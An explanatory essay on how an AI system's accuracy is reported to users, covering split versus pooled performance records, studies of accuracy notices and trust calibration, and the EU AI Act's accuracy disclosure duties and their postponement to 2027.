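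Caution can also make a system look more capable than it is. Half the participants thought another player was choosing the drone's locations, although the same software chose them for everyone. In this group, more than 60% of those with a weak, cautious drone called it highly capable, and only 25% recognised it as weak and cautious. The drone had succeeded more often because the software chose safer locations. A company can produce the same effect by testing its product mostly on easy cases.

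### Separate records for separate tasks

Suppose a program estimates the cost of car repairs, and an estimate counts as correct if it is within 10% of the final bill. The program is right on 95 of 100 common cars and 12 of 20 rare ones. Its pooled record is 107 of 120, or 89%, which understates its accuracy on common cars and greatly overstates it on rare ones. The pooled figure predicts future performance only for a garage where one car in six is rare. The program would be right about 78% of the time in a garage where half the cars are rare, and 60% of the time in a workshop that repairs only rare cars.

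Testing the program on another 900 common cars would raise the pooled figure to 94% if it did equally well on them. The higher figure would mislead the specialist even more, because the program would be no better.

Separate performance histograms would show the difference at once, and could also show how serious the errors are. Suppose the estimates have these errors:

| Error in the estimate | Common cars | Rare cars | Pooled |
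|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 95 | 12 | 107 |
| 11–30% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| More than 30% | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 120 |

A customer who saw the pooled chart would think that any estimate had about a one in 15 chance of being badly wrong. The separate charts show a risk of one in 100 for common cars and about one in three for rare ones. A mechanic who saw them could accept most estimates for common cars and work out those for rare cars by hand. Biswas and colleagues recommend showing a chatbot's reliability separately for each kind of task for similar reasons, though they didn't test such a display.

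Dividing a record leaves less evidence in each part. With the uniform prior used earlier for short records, the 95% ranges are:

| Record | Range for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Common cars, 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |
| Rare cars, 12 of 20 | 38% to 78% |
| Pooled, 107 of 120 | 82% to 94% |

The pooled range is much narrower than the one for rare cars, but it describes accuracy across all cars, and the owner of a rare car needs to know the accuracy on rare ones. Twenty cases are enough to show that the program does worse on rare cars, but not how much worse. If it were 89% accurate on them, the chance of it getting 12 or fewer right out of 20 would be less than one in a thousand.

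Splitting the rare cars again, into four makes with five cars each, would give almost no information about each make. A make with three correct estimates out of five could have a true accuracy anywhere from 22% to 88%. Anyone who divides a record in enough ways will also find a group that looks bad by chance, so developers should choose the groups before they look at the results. The only real solution is to test more rare cases, which can be expensive. The developer would need about 370 rare cars to estimate the accuracy on them to within 5 percentage points.

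## Accuracy notices before first use, from a scheduling assistant to the EU AI Act

People form expectations of a program before they see it work. A mechanic about to use a repair-cost program for the first time can compare its error rates only with what they imagine it can do. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested whether an accuracy notice shown before first use makes people more willing to accept a program's mistakes. It did for one version of their scheduling assistant but not for another that was equally accurate. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require the makers of some AI systems to declare how accurate those systems are.

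### Three ways to prepare users for errors

The program was a scheduling assistant in a copy of the Outlook inbox. It highlighted sentences that seemed to be meeting requests, and clicking one opened a shortcut with the date and time filled in. When the assistant missed a request, the user had to spot it and type in the details. In early tests, people expected the assistant to be right about 75% of the time. The researchers set its accuracy to 50% so that it would disappoint most of them.

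They designed three notices:

- The accuracy indicator was a half-filled gauge with the figure 50% and a short description.
- The example-based explanation showed four sentences, from an obvious request to one that probably wasn't, with the assistant's verdict on each. One verdict was arguably wrong, because the assistant did not recognise "Can we discuss in the morning?" as a request.
- The control slider let users choose between fewer highlights, which would miss some requests, and more highlights, which would include more false ones.

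In the first study, participants tried the assistant on four emails and then saw one or more of the notices. The analysis covered 116 people. The accuracy indicator correctly stated that the assistant was right half the time. People who saw it lowered their expected accuracy from 77% to 68%, only about a third of the way to the true figure. Among the others, expected accuracy rose from 74% to 79%.

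The other two notices also had the intended effects. People who saw the explanation rated their understanding of the assistant at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for those who didn't. The researchers didn't test whether they understood it better. The slider raised people's sense of control from 4.7 to 5.6.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

In the second study, participants handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. One version avoided misses, and the other avoided false alarms. The analysis covered 325 people.

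| | Version that avoids misses | Version that avoids false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Requests found | 5 | 5 |
| Requests missed | 2 | 8 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Overall accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Share of requests found | 71% | 38% |
| Share of highlights that were right | 38% | 71% |
| Users' estimate of its accuracy | 71% | 58% |
| Users' acceptance, out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.12 |

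Like many designers, the researchers expected people to prefer fewer false alarms, but people preferred fewer misses. The researchers suggest this is because misses take more effort to recover from. Suppose that ignoring a false highlight takes 2 seconds and arranging a missed meeting by hand takes 30. Dealing with the errors over the 20 emails would then take 76 seconds with the version that avoids misses and 244 seconds with the other, even though both are 50% accurate.

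The preference would probably reverse if the assistant accepted invitations by itself, since each false alarm could then add a nonexistent meeting to the user's calendar. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend prioritizing the avoidance of misses only when the user makes the final decision and can easily ignore false alarms. For cancer screening, they advise designers to consider how serious each kind of error is.

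The wording of the question may explain part of the difference in perceived accuracy. Its scale ran from never to always correctly detecting meetings, so participants could reasonably have answered with the share of requests that the assistant found, and one version did find a much larger share. The accuracy indicator was similarly ambiguous, because it described 50% as the percentage of correct meeting detections. Someone who took this to mean that the assistant would find half the requests would have been wrong about both versions.

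The two groups also received different emails. The counts imply that 13 of the 20 emails contained a meeting request in the group whose version missed more requests, compared with 7 in the other group. The first group therefore had nearly twice as many meetings to arrange, which could by itself have made the assistant seem less helpful.

### Acceptance without better use

The researchers measured acceptance by averaging five ratings, including whether people would use the assistant, recommend it or find it annoying. They compared people who had seen a single notice with people who had seen none.

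| Version | Acceptance with no notice | Acceptance with one notice | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids misses | 6.02 | 5.57 | No |
| Avoids false alarms | 4.56 | 5.23 | Yes |

Kocielnik and colleagues explain this with the expectation confirmation model, a theory that satisfaction depends on the gap between what people expect and what they experience. Users of the version that avoids misses expected 76% accuracy and thought they got 71%, so there was little disappointment for a notice to prevent. Users of the other version expected 75% and thought they got 58%. The explanation fits the results, but the two groups without a notice contained only 21 and 23 people, so the difference between the versions needs to be replicated.

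Among users of the version that avoids false alarms, acceptance fell by 0.81 points after the task if they had seen no notice. It fell by 0.29 points with the accuracy indicator, a borderline improvement (*p* < .1), and by 0.17 points with the slider, a significant improvement. The slider seems not to have changed what the assistant did, because the researchers had fixed its answers in advance. Feeling in control may have been enough to limit the drop, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues let people actually adjust a model's forecasts.

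Higher acceptance benefits the company that makes the assistant, but it doesn't show that people relied on it more appropriately. The notices had no detectable effect on how accurately or how quickly people handled their emails. The theory implies that a company could please its users by understating a product's accuracy. Some marketing researchers have used such deception to set expectations, but Kocielnik and colleagues point out that users would eventually discover the truth through continued use.

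### A warning that did not lower trust

A notice can also describe when a system is likely to fail. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom and an AI that looked for skin cancer in photographs. All participants first read about the system, including its overall accuracy. One group then saw no examples of its predictions, and three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same mole could greatly change the AI's answer.

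Everyone then rated 15 predictions without learning which were right. People who had received the warning trusted the predictions more, rating them 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. They also estimated the AI's accuracy about six points higher.

The warning itself may not have caused this difference. The best comparison is with the group that saw one confident and one unconfident prediction but no warning. Its trust was only about two points lower than the warned group's, which is not a significant difference (*p* = .42). The examples may have made the system seem more familiar or its makers more open. The study does show that stating a limitation prominently did not noticeably lower people's trust, although they had registered the limitation.

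Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the information they received beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust ratings and measures of the AI's performance, while the information explained about 3%. But the AI performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap would have differed between sets even if every participant had rated every prediction at 70. Much of the 31% could therefore arise without anyone noticing how well the AI was doing. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the information explained about 5%.

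Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants had no outcome feedback and little knowledge of their own to check the AI against. The study also measured only self-reported trust, and participants never had to decide whether to follow the AI.

### Ninety-six attempts to calibrate trust

A warning that raises trust can still make people safer. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) describes an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues in which people learned what an automated vehicle could and couldn't do. Their trust rose whether the vehicle was highly capable or not, but they had fewer accidents with the less capable one. Someone who knows where a system fails can take over there and trust it more elsewhere. Researchers can't distinguish this from misplaced confidence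 using a single trust rating.

Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 publications on attempts to calibrate trust and found mixed results. Without help, people usually trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but in some studies they trusted poor systems too much and good ones too little. Information about uncertainty, confidence and reliability often helped, although it sometimes added to users' workload. The reviewers conclude that making a system more transparent is not a complete solution.

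Timing made a difference in several studies. McGuirl and Sarter found that reliability information improved calibration more when the system kept it up to date than when the display was fixed. Okamura and Yamada found that people did better with a cue that appeared only when they were relying on the system too much or too little than with performance information that was always visible. Both results suggest that information is more useful when it reaches people while they work than when they read it once in a notice.

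The review also shows that this evidence is uncertain. Most studies could establish only that people trusted a better system more than a worse one, not that they trusted either the right amount. Only 18 of the publications compared people's reliance with an ideal. None of the studies took place in the field, and only two publications concerned medicine.

Contrary to the scheduling study, one experiment in the review found that false alarms reduced trust more than misses did. It was one of a group of studies in which participants screened for dangerous objects or people, where each false alarm may require a search. The two findings are compatible if people judge errors by the trouble they cause. A developer therefore can't assume that users of a new product will mind one kind of error more than the other.

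### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets special rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). The provider of such a system, usually the company that develops it, must supply instructions for use to its deployers, the people or organisations that use the system under their own authority for something other than a personal activity. For example, an employer that buys a program to sort job applications is a deployer.

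The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what the instructions must contain, including:

- the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, with the metrics used
- any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
- "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular people or groups on whom it will be used
- "where applicable", information that helps deployers interpret the system's output and use it appropriately

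Article 15 also requires providers to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions (European Commission, *Article 15*). Recital 74, one of the passages explaining the law's purpose, urges providers to communicate this information clearly and without misleading statements (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*).

Article 14 concerns the people a deployer assigns to oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables these people, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations and to remain aware of automation bias. The article describes this bias as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output.

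None of these duties applied by the end of 2026. The main starting date had been 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed it because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 to 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are, or help to keep safe, regulated products covered by Annex I.

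If a provider lawfully sells a loan-assessment program before the starting date, the new duties apply only after a significant change to its design, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private bank could go on using an unchanged program without the declaration for much longer.

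### The legal duty and the evidence

The Act requires more than a single percentage. It also covers accuracy in different circumstances and for different groups, the kind of information that would have warned the owner of a rare car about the repair program. But the Act lets providers decide which metrics are relevant, and their choice can hide a lot about how a program performs. Suppose two programs each sort 1,000 job applicants, of whom 100 are suitable.

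| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 10 | 90 |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 90 | 10 |
| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 10 | 90 |
| Unsuitable applicants rejected | 890 | 810 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 50% | 50% |

A provider could declare the last two figures without revealing that program A rejects nine out of ten suitable people. Recruiters wouldn't discover this by using the program either, because they would see only the shortlist, and half the people on it would be suitable whichever program they used. The figure that distinguishes the two programs is the share of suitable applicants each one finds, which is 10% for program A and 90% for the other.

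The declaration goes to the employer, who may not be the person reading the applications. It helps the employer decide whether to buy a program more than it helps a recruiter decide whether to overrule it about one applicant. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring that overseers can understand the system. Article 26 adds that deployers must ensure overseers have competence, training, authority and support, as the unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. But the recruiter may still have seen the accuracy figure only in a training session months earlier, and stated figures lose much of their influence once people see the system's results for themselves.

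The 2026 amendments also softened the duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. The change reduces the burden on small firms but makes it less certain that a recruiter will understand the figures in the instructions.

Article 14's reference to automation bias addresses overreliance but not underreliance, which such a warning could make worse. Overseers who keep automation bias in mind may become more suspicious of a system without getting better at finding its errors, as happened when Li and colleagues warned people that an AI was overconfident. The duty to help overseers understand the system's capacities as well as its limitations is better suited to preventing both mistakes.

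The Act requires instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but it doesn't specify whether to give error rates as counts or percentages, or whether to display them beside each decision. This is defensible, because no format has improved reliance consistently enough to be required by law. The Commission's planned guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and the technical standards could still add detail before December 2027. They could call for providers to report misses and false alarms separately, and to test the instructions on the people who will make the decisions. A useful test would measure whether those people overrule the system in the right cases, because the scheduling assistant's users became happier with it without using it any better.
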